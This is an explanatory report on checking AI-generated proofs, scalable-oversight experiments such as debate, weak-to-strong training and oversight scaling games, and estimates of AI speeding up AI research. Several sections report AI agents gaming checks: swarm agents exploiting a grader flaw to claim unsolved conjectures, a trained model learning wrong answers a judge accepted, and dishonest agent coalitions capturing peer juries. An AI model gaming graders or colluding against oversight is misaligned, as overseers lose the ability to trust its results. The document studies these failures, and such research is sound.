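Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that it is the statement they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone could write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The claim looks right, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the claim. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

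Anthropic guarded against this by using a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

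Checking a theorem's statement can take much less work than checking its proof. Buzzard discusses the company Axiom's computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry whose proof is very long. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that fix its meaning. Reading those at 400 lines an hour would take 14 hours, though definitions this technical would surely take longer. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes one way to make such checking easier. The project kept the final statements separate from the proofs, so reviewers could judge what was to be proved in Lean without following the agents' work.

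Five experts faced this problem in November 2026, when they reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, exists as a well-defined theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

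The checking took weeks. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions with the standard ones and hoped to release the proof the following week. By 25 November they had reported on OpenAI's first submission, but that day they released the rest of OpenAI's material marked as unassessed. They had wanted to hold such material back for a short, fixed period while they examined it, but decided that physicists as a whole should debate that policy first.

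People also have to work out what a proven result means, which can take longer than checking the proof. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as more than 17 million lines of Lean. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof within a day. Reading the proof at 400 lines an hour would take almost 22 working years. Alpöge had released no written version of the argument, in part because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. A rewrite five days later cut the proof to 112,827 lines, or about 35 days' reading, but mathematicians still had to understand why it works.

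A proof checker cannot determine who deserves credit for a proof. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on. OpenAI started working on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that turned out to be about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see that work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models. Finding out whether it did would require records of how OpenAI trained its models and people willing to examine them.

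### Work without a quick verdict

Even mathematics is much harder to check without a formal proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that worked without a proof checker and reported significant mistakes in all 11 OpenAI papers it examined. Someone then has to read the papers closely enough to judge whether the reviewer is right.

Most office work has no equivalent of Lean. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI ability. Faisal, citing METR's update, also reports that models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

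An agent can't work through business strategies quickly if each one takes months to test. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent whether free delivery would bring in enough customers to pay for itself. It might take three months of sales to find out. An agent that needed 45 tries, like the one with a 5% chance of success, would take more than 11 years. Running more agents wouldn't help much, because they would all have to test their ideas on the same customers. A simulated shop would give faster results, but the agent might find a strategy that works only in the simulation.

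Judging whether a model is safe is harder still, since the behaviour that matters most may be rare. If a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, testers need to check about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a minute each, that would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. This assumes that testers recognise the harm and that the test tasks resemble those the model is given in use.

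## Experiments on overseeing systems faster or more capable than the overseer

Overseers can lack the time to check an AI system's work or the ability to judge it. Testers looking for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would recognise it if they saw it, but they don't have time to look at enough tasks. Similarly, if a shop's AI agent changes 2,000 prices overnight, the owner could check them all against the suppliers' lists, but it would take about a week. More time doesn't help overseers who cannot tell good work from bad. If the agent gives advice on another country's customs law, the owner could study it for a week and still not know whether it was right.

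Pauses, extra staff and automatic tests all narrow the gap in time, so by the first test for a new kind of problem, that gap is usually a question of resources. The gap in ability is a better candidate, because adding people helps little if none of them can judge the work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, asks how scientists will validate the large number of AI-generated ideas it expects, which involves both gaps. Researchers can imitate the gap in ability by having a weak model judge a strong one. The experiment that showed the gap in time most clearly was designed to study something else.

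### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In September 2026, Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the team wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates. The team asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, some simple and others unsolved. The agents could post on a public board and send private messages, and every accepted proof went into a library they could all read. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only the grader enforced this.

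The agents started at 11:18 and had properly solved 37 of the conjectures by 12:15. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader. The grader checked that the text of a conjecture was unchanged but could miss a change in its meaning, so an agent could prove something trivial and get credit for the original. Over the next 27 minutes, agents got credit for the other 34 conjectures without solving them.

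Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that 9% of the agents used the flaw despite their instructions, and another 5% joined in after hesitating. A further 24% objected and refused to cheat. These agents warned others, filed bug reports or proposed repairs, and one announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored order. The remaining 62% never learned of the flaw because the cheating was over so quickly.

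The agents that changed course had reasons a person might recognise. False proofs kept appearing in the library, which suggested that the threat of rejection was a bluff. Each conjecture also left the pool once the grader had accepted a proof of it, so an honest agent could waste hours of computing if a rival used the trick to get a proof accepted first.

The agents had a channel for complaints, but nobody monitored it during the run, and the researchers read the objections afterwards. Oversight delay includes the time taken to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The agents had noticed the problems and done much of the work of understanding them, but they could not remove a false proof or stop an offender, and no person was there to decide or act.

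A person on duty could probably have stopped the fault from spreading. Accepted proofs arrived about every 92 seconds in the first hour and every 48 seconds after that, although the remaining conjectures were presumably harder. An alarm on that rate, or a rule that closed the library after the first few complaints, would have taken very little effort. The run is therefore good evidence that agents can spread a fault before anyone looks, but poor evidence that people could not have controlled it. It was also a single run with 100 copies of one model, all reading the same library, so the shares do not represent 100 independent choices and could be quite different in another run.

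### Agents that police one another

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, came out on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, it ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions, again using 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but mostly with newer Gemini 4 models. When the agents had no means of enforcement, between 44% and 50% of proofs were false. In the September run, 34 of 71 proofs (48%) were false, which is within that range.

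When the agents had ways to police one another, including juries that could decide on sanctions, they retracted every false proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agent. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. This greatly narrows the gap in time, because the agents doing the policing work as fast as those breaking the rules.

The arrangement failed when a dishonest coalition made up about half of the group, because it could take over juries drawn from the agents' peers and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries, and juries of agents designated as police, resisted this better. A coalition could grow this large if the agents were copies of one model, since they could share a fault and one bad update could make many of them dishonest at once.

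False proofs are also unusually easy to expose, since any agent can point to the trick. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which tested rules and reporting in a simulated society of agents, found that reports mattered when they came with conclusive proof, but the agent most inclined to offend behaved as before. It also describes an earlier experiment with a marketplace of 18 agents, in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of every trade worked better than sanctions or a court. The equivalent for the mathematicians' grader would be to repair its flaw, which is simpler than organising juries if someone has found the flaw.

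Agents do not always copy another agent's rule-breaking. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents impossible tasks and let some of them know that another agent had broken the rules without being punished. In all 14 such episodes, across two sets of tools, a model named Fable escalated the problem instead of breaking the rules. However, Fable often treated the example as a trap in its reasoning, so it might behave differently if the example looked genuine. In Google DeepMind's run, by contrast, agents could see for themselves that the false proofs had passed.

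### Debate

Policing works when the agents can tell that something is wrong. An overseer that can't judge an answer needs help, which may have to come from another AI system. In debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can still recognise it when the other system points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

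Early results from debate were promising when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used this setup, model judges reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate has helped less when the judge can also see the passage. Some of the early gain therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked, and not from the judge reasoning better.

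Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people, collecting 507 judgments over five experiments. Non-expert participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 for both, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful.

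This is a real gain, but the accuracy is still modest, since random guessing would give 50%. The people who read debates also started about ten points lower than those who heard from a consultant, so they had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy on it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant. The best result came from groups whose members' votes carried different weights, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

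Models did not benefit as reliably from judging debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. When a panel of similar judges discussed a debate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. In more varied panels, the opposite happened. A company that replaces its human judges with a committee of identical models may therefore lose some of the benefit of debate.

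Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. In each debate, one model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with a proposer arguing alone. The judge's score is the average of how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. In the table below, the percentages show the share of problems each model solves by itself, and the last column shows how many points debate added to the judge's score.

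| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

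Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but debate helped it as much as it helped a judge nearly as able as its debaters. So a wide gap in ability does not by itself make oversight fail. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two of five judge-critic pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. Because there were so few pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis. They also found that a single critique brought almost all the benefit, which matters when an overseer is short of time as well as ability. A full debate of the kind Carro and colleagues used is about 600 words long and takes perhaps three minutes to read, so judging 1,000 answers that way would take about 50 hours.

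Judges face more pressure in training, where a model scores higher for each answer the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on maths problems, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

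The two-point gain matters less than accuracy staying near its peak, because developers who train a model on work without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and would not know when to stop. But the critic found a weakness in the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, until Kenton and colleagues imposed limits of up to 150 words. The limit keeps the contest fair but prevents the critic from properly explaining a complicated fault.

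### Weak teachers and strong students

A debate judge has to assess each answer, whereas weak-to-strong training tests whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a teacher that often makes mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could supervise reliably. Less than three years later, the translation of Bun added about a million lines.

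As they had no superhuman model to study, Burns and colleagues had a small model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct answers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

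If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the strong model would have scored 90% if trained on correct answers, training has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher exactly would score 60% and recover none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model can already do the task well, so the teacher only has to indicate which task it is. Results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to how developers train models to behave as people want.

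The method works less well as the gap between teacher and student widens. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found in image recognition that a student recovered much of the gap when its teacher was almost as good as the student could be, and less as the teacher got worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found mathematically that the teacher's quality limits the student's, and that too much training makes the student learn the teacher's errors.

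Burns and colleagues also list reasons why supervising a superhuman model could be harder. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who were good at the tasks in the experiment, but no such text exists for abilities beyond human level. A model trained on human writing may also imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The reward for confidence encourages a strong model to keep its own answer when its teacher's differs. That is useful when the model has learned what people want and the teacher has made a mistake, but it would be harmful if the model had learned the wrong goal.

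### Success rates at different gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent, and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

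Here d is how far the overseer's rating at that game is below its opponent's. If they are equal, the overseer wins half the time, and if it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time. A model's rating at a game can rise faster or slower than its general ability, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each role in each game. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

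| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The overseer contributes almost nothing in Debate, where the success rate is 51.7% and a judge who guesses is right half the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so their much lower success rates can't be compared directly with Debate's.

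These figures are projections from the fitted curves. They assume that oversight can proceed in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They also use whichever number of steps works best. In the coding games that the models played, even the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest inspectors, so the 10% depends heavily on extending the curves. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. The estimates fall smoothly as the gap grows, but much of that smoothness comes from the Elo formula, so they provide little evidence about whether real oversight would fail at a threshold.

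Whether greater general ability favoured the overseer depended on the game. In debate, it did, because more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In the coding game, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did. The stronger attackers were more likely to write a faulty program that ran, but they were no better at hiding the faults.

Engels and colleagues also worked out what happens when oversight has to succeed repeatedly, as it would if each model helped to build the next. Suppose every handover to a new model has a 10% chance of failing, and any failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control after ten handovers is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and it falls to one half after 6.6 handovers. At one handover every three months, it reaches one half in about 20 months. If AI research goes twice as fast, it does so in about ten months, even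 though no single handover is riskier. A company can therefore make a gap in ability more urgent just by releasing models faster.

### Catching errors in code and research

AI systems can also review work without a debate. *VeriLoop* (2026) tested this on 16 research projects carried out by AI agents, seven of which contained defects such as subtle bugs, contradictory figures or unsupported claims about causes. Automatic checks flagged five of the seven, one of them partly by luck. With an AI auditor added, the system flagged all seven and passed all nine sound projects. When the automatic checks could block a project over any doubtful number, only seven of the nine sound projects passed.

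Catching all seven defects is weak evidence of reliability, because a reviewer that catches only 65% of defects would still do so about one time in 20. The auditors made 245 trials, but these were repeated trials on the same 16 projects, so they provide little evidence about results on a new project. *VeriLoop* also ran the automatic checks on 18 new projects, and the checks raised few false alarms. But those projects were sound, so the test couldn't show how many new defects the checks would catch.

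Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques written by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, although the models sometimes reported problems that did not exist. The earlier study found that larger models were better critics but also wrote work that was harder to criticise. Whether such review remains effective as models improve therefore depends on whether their critiques improve faster than their work becomes harder to criticise, and on whether people have time to investigate the false alarms.

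Nearly all of these experiments use problems that somebody has already solved, because researchers cannot count an overseer's mistakes without knowing the right answers. Researchers create the gap in ability by choosing a weak overseer. Such tests can reveal that a method fails even under easy conditions, and they can show how it fails, as with the overlong critiques. They cannot measure how often an overseer would catch mistakes in work that nobody can check. They also cannot show how often a system would hide a fault without being told to, because in most of them the researchers planted the faults or assigned the wrong side of the argument.

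### Reading a model's reasoning

An overseer who cannot judge a reasoning model's answer might still be able to judge the steps it wrote out before answering, which are sometimes very informative. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the agents' notes and messages showed why some had cheated and others had objected, which the list of accepted proofs could not show. In *The Troy Moment*, Fable's reasoning showed that it had often suspected a trap, and someone who saw only its good behaviour would have missed this.

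But explanations can make an overseer more trusting without making it more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found that when a proposer argued for its own answer, the judge became more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who questioned a single consultant did no better afterwards. In both studies, a critic helped more than further explanation from the same side. These arguments were written to persuade a judge, however, and a model's private reasoning might be more useful.

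An overseer can also have far too much to read, as with the messages between the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Even in Google DeepMind's much smaller experiment, most of the agents missed the cheating around them. An overseer can use another model to summarise the reasoning or search it for warning signs. Oversight then depends on that model picking out what matters and on the overseer being willing to check what it reports.

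A model's explanation of its answer may be short and clear yet not describe the computation that produced the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of every debate that Carro and colleagues staged, and it argued coherently for the false statement as well as the true one. Fluent reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what a model relied on. Training can make a model's solutions easier for a weaker model to check, but Elasky and colleagues note that this makes the reasoning more legible without necessarily making its conclusion true.

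The shop's owner could test an agent's explanation by changing something the explanation does not mention. Suppose the agent says it based a delivery charge on the parcel's weight. If the owner changes only the customer's postcode and the charge goes up, the explanation left something out. This test takes two runs and no expertise, but the owner has to think of testing the postcode.

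## Measurements of AI's role in AI companies' own research

Outside oversight experiments, AI companies now give agents problems whose answers nobody knows, including much of the research that goes into their next models. Four measurements show how large AI's role in that research has become: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research that AI leads, how much work each researcher gets done, and how fast the models improve. The speed of improvement matters most for control because it determines how long people have to examine one model before the next arrives.

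AI can write more of the code, lead more of the research and raise each researcher's output without making the models improve much faster. Suppose a researcher spends ten days testing an idea, with two days writing code, five waiting for an experiment to run and three interpreting the results. If an agent writes the code almost instantly, AI's share of the code rises to 100%, but the test still takes eight days. If the agent also interprets the results, AI leads the work, but the test still takes at least five days. The researcher could then supervise ten agents testing ten ideas at once. But if everyone at the company does this, they compete for the same chips, and the tenth idea may add less than the first.

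The pace of model improvement can also rise without the other measurements changing. More chips or a better training method would make a company's models improve faster even if people still wrote every line of code.

### Anthropic's own figures

In its 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news outlet Infobae. Anthropic also reported that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In an earlier post, it had reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter and called that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The two figures may count code differently, but nothing else suggests that research at Anthropic became more than five times as productive from one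 quarter to the next, so the amount of code is a poor guide to the amount of research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring research directly by tracking how much of it AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

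IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were on a scale devised by Epoch AI.

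A model may rate work by models from its own family too highly. A constant bias could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but the placement of the line between collaborating and leading might. If many tasks were just short of that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. An unweighted count of tasks also treats a routine chore as equal in importance to a decision about the next model's design.

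*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that AI generates half of Google's new code. Neither the forecast nor the share of code measures how much more each researcher gets done.

### How much more researchers get done

Most estimates of work per researcher are self-reported. In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected this gap because AI makes it worthwhile to do some tasks that people would otherwise have skipped, and those tasks tend to be worth less. The same respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected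 a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

People find it hard to judge accurately how much AI speeds them up. In the same month, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. By October, some informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack produced speed-up estimates as high as 12 times.

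Such multiples can also mean different things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a fourfold gain strictly. AI would have to be as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were having that effect. An engineer who produces four times as much code could honestly report a fourfold gain and still fall well short of this standard.

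METR's Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's code figures to estimate the gain in researchers' productivity. If each line of code is as good as before and no more verbose, the standard economic models Kwa tried all imply that eight times as much code makes researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The assumption about the code is the weakest part of the argument, and the later figure of 45 times makes it harder to believe.

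### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up a company's research. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing, training compute, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models.

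The main public evidence is a set of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the central result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, or nearly two years of earlier progress in one year. Other choices gave different answers:

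| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's scores, other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores of models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for October 2026, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative than the 95% interval, which reflects how much the scores vary within one analysis but not how much the result depends on the choice of analysis. Every estimate shows some acceleration, but the lowest, 1.1, would hardly affect anyone's plans.

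METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own scores would be the better guide to Anthropic.

Readers have also disagreed about the shape of the trend. A single large improvement can look like faster progress when a straight line is fitted through it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the public models alone could support the view that Anthropic's Mythos model was a one-off jump in an otherwise steady trend. The unreleased models that METR added make this view hard to maintain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter who redrew METR's graph agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump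 followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a one-off jump does not imply that later progress will be faster.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but it has no decisive evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the matter. Other factors probably contributed to the gains in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

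The 80% applies only to the extra progress. If models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, the extra is 0.9, and AI's part of it is about 0.7. Without that part, Anthropic would still be improving its models at nearly 1.2 times the old rate. On these figures, AI's new contribution makes up a little under two fifths of the company's current progress.

AI mainly makes people faster rather than replacing them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This does not establish that AI-driven improvement in AI can sustain itself, because that depends on the returns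 to research, which Naam and others dispute.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that even a doubling of the pace of AI progress implies a far larger effect on researchers. Capability grows through both better software and more training compute. If each normally adds one unit of progress a year, the total is two. Doubling that to four while compute still adds one requires software to add three, triple its usual amount. If software normally supplied two thirds of the progress, software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

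Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

pace of software progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. That would be like each researcher fitting ten working days into one, rather than like having ten times as many researchers.

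The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for two thirds and experiments for one third, tripling the pace would take about five times the labour, and with the shares reversed it would take 27 times. Cotra notes that an estimate of ten is close to the 12 times that staff reported. But METR gave those polls little weight because the respondents had not thought about their answers for long, so the agreement between two rough figures isn't strong support for either. Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require AI's help to keep growing faster than the remaining problems get harder, and we can't tell from a year of scores whether it will.

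### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

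METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say which kinds of evidence were missing. Readers can therefore check much of the case that scores rose faster, but they have to trust METR on the 80% figure and the lack of bottlenecks, which are the conclusions that matter most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

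Anthropic's private and public accounts also differed in emphasis. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The version that METR read in private gave a best estimate slightly under double and called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, but a reader of the public one would have thought the company was further from a doubling than its own evidence suggested.

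Brinsa argues that any oversight has to happen between an advance inside a company and its public disclosure. According to METR, Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, and the detailed outside assessment came 13 months later. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because nobody can measure a new trend until there are several models to plot. Regulators would still have to decide what to do after noticing the trend, which would add to the delay.

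### Acceleration at other companies

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found that progress sped up across the industry, for a different reason. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on each of four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests.

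A pair of straight lines fit each of the three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier kinds. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because companies had not trained their models for such tight conditions, though there were also too few early results to detect a change easily.

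Epoch's result is a reason to be careful about attributing faster progress to AI's role in research. Models improved much faster after companies changed how they trained them and let them do more computing per answer, and these changes alone would have sped up progress even if AI had done none of the research. METR's comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, includes the arrival of reasoning models, so the later speed-up is in addition to at least part of that change. Another improvement in training could still account for some of it. METR's main reasons for attributing most of the later speed-up to AI are in the redacted evidence.

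The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has also concluded that AI is speeding up AI development. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors on 29 November, describes companies using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". The directors consider it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, and whether AI systems could develop stronger successors with no people taking part. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and these quotations come from the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

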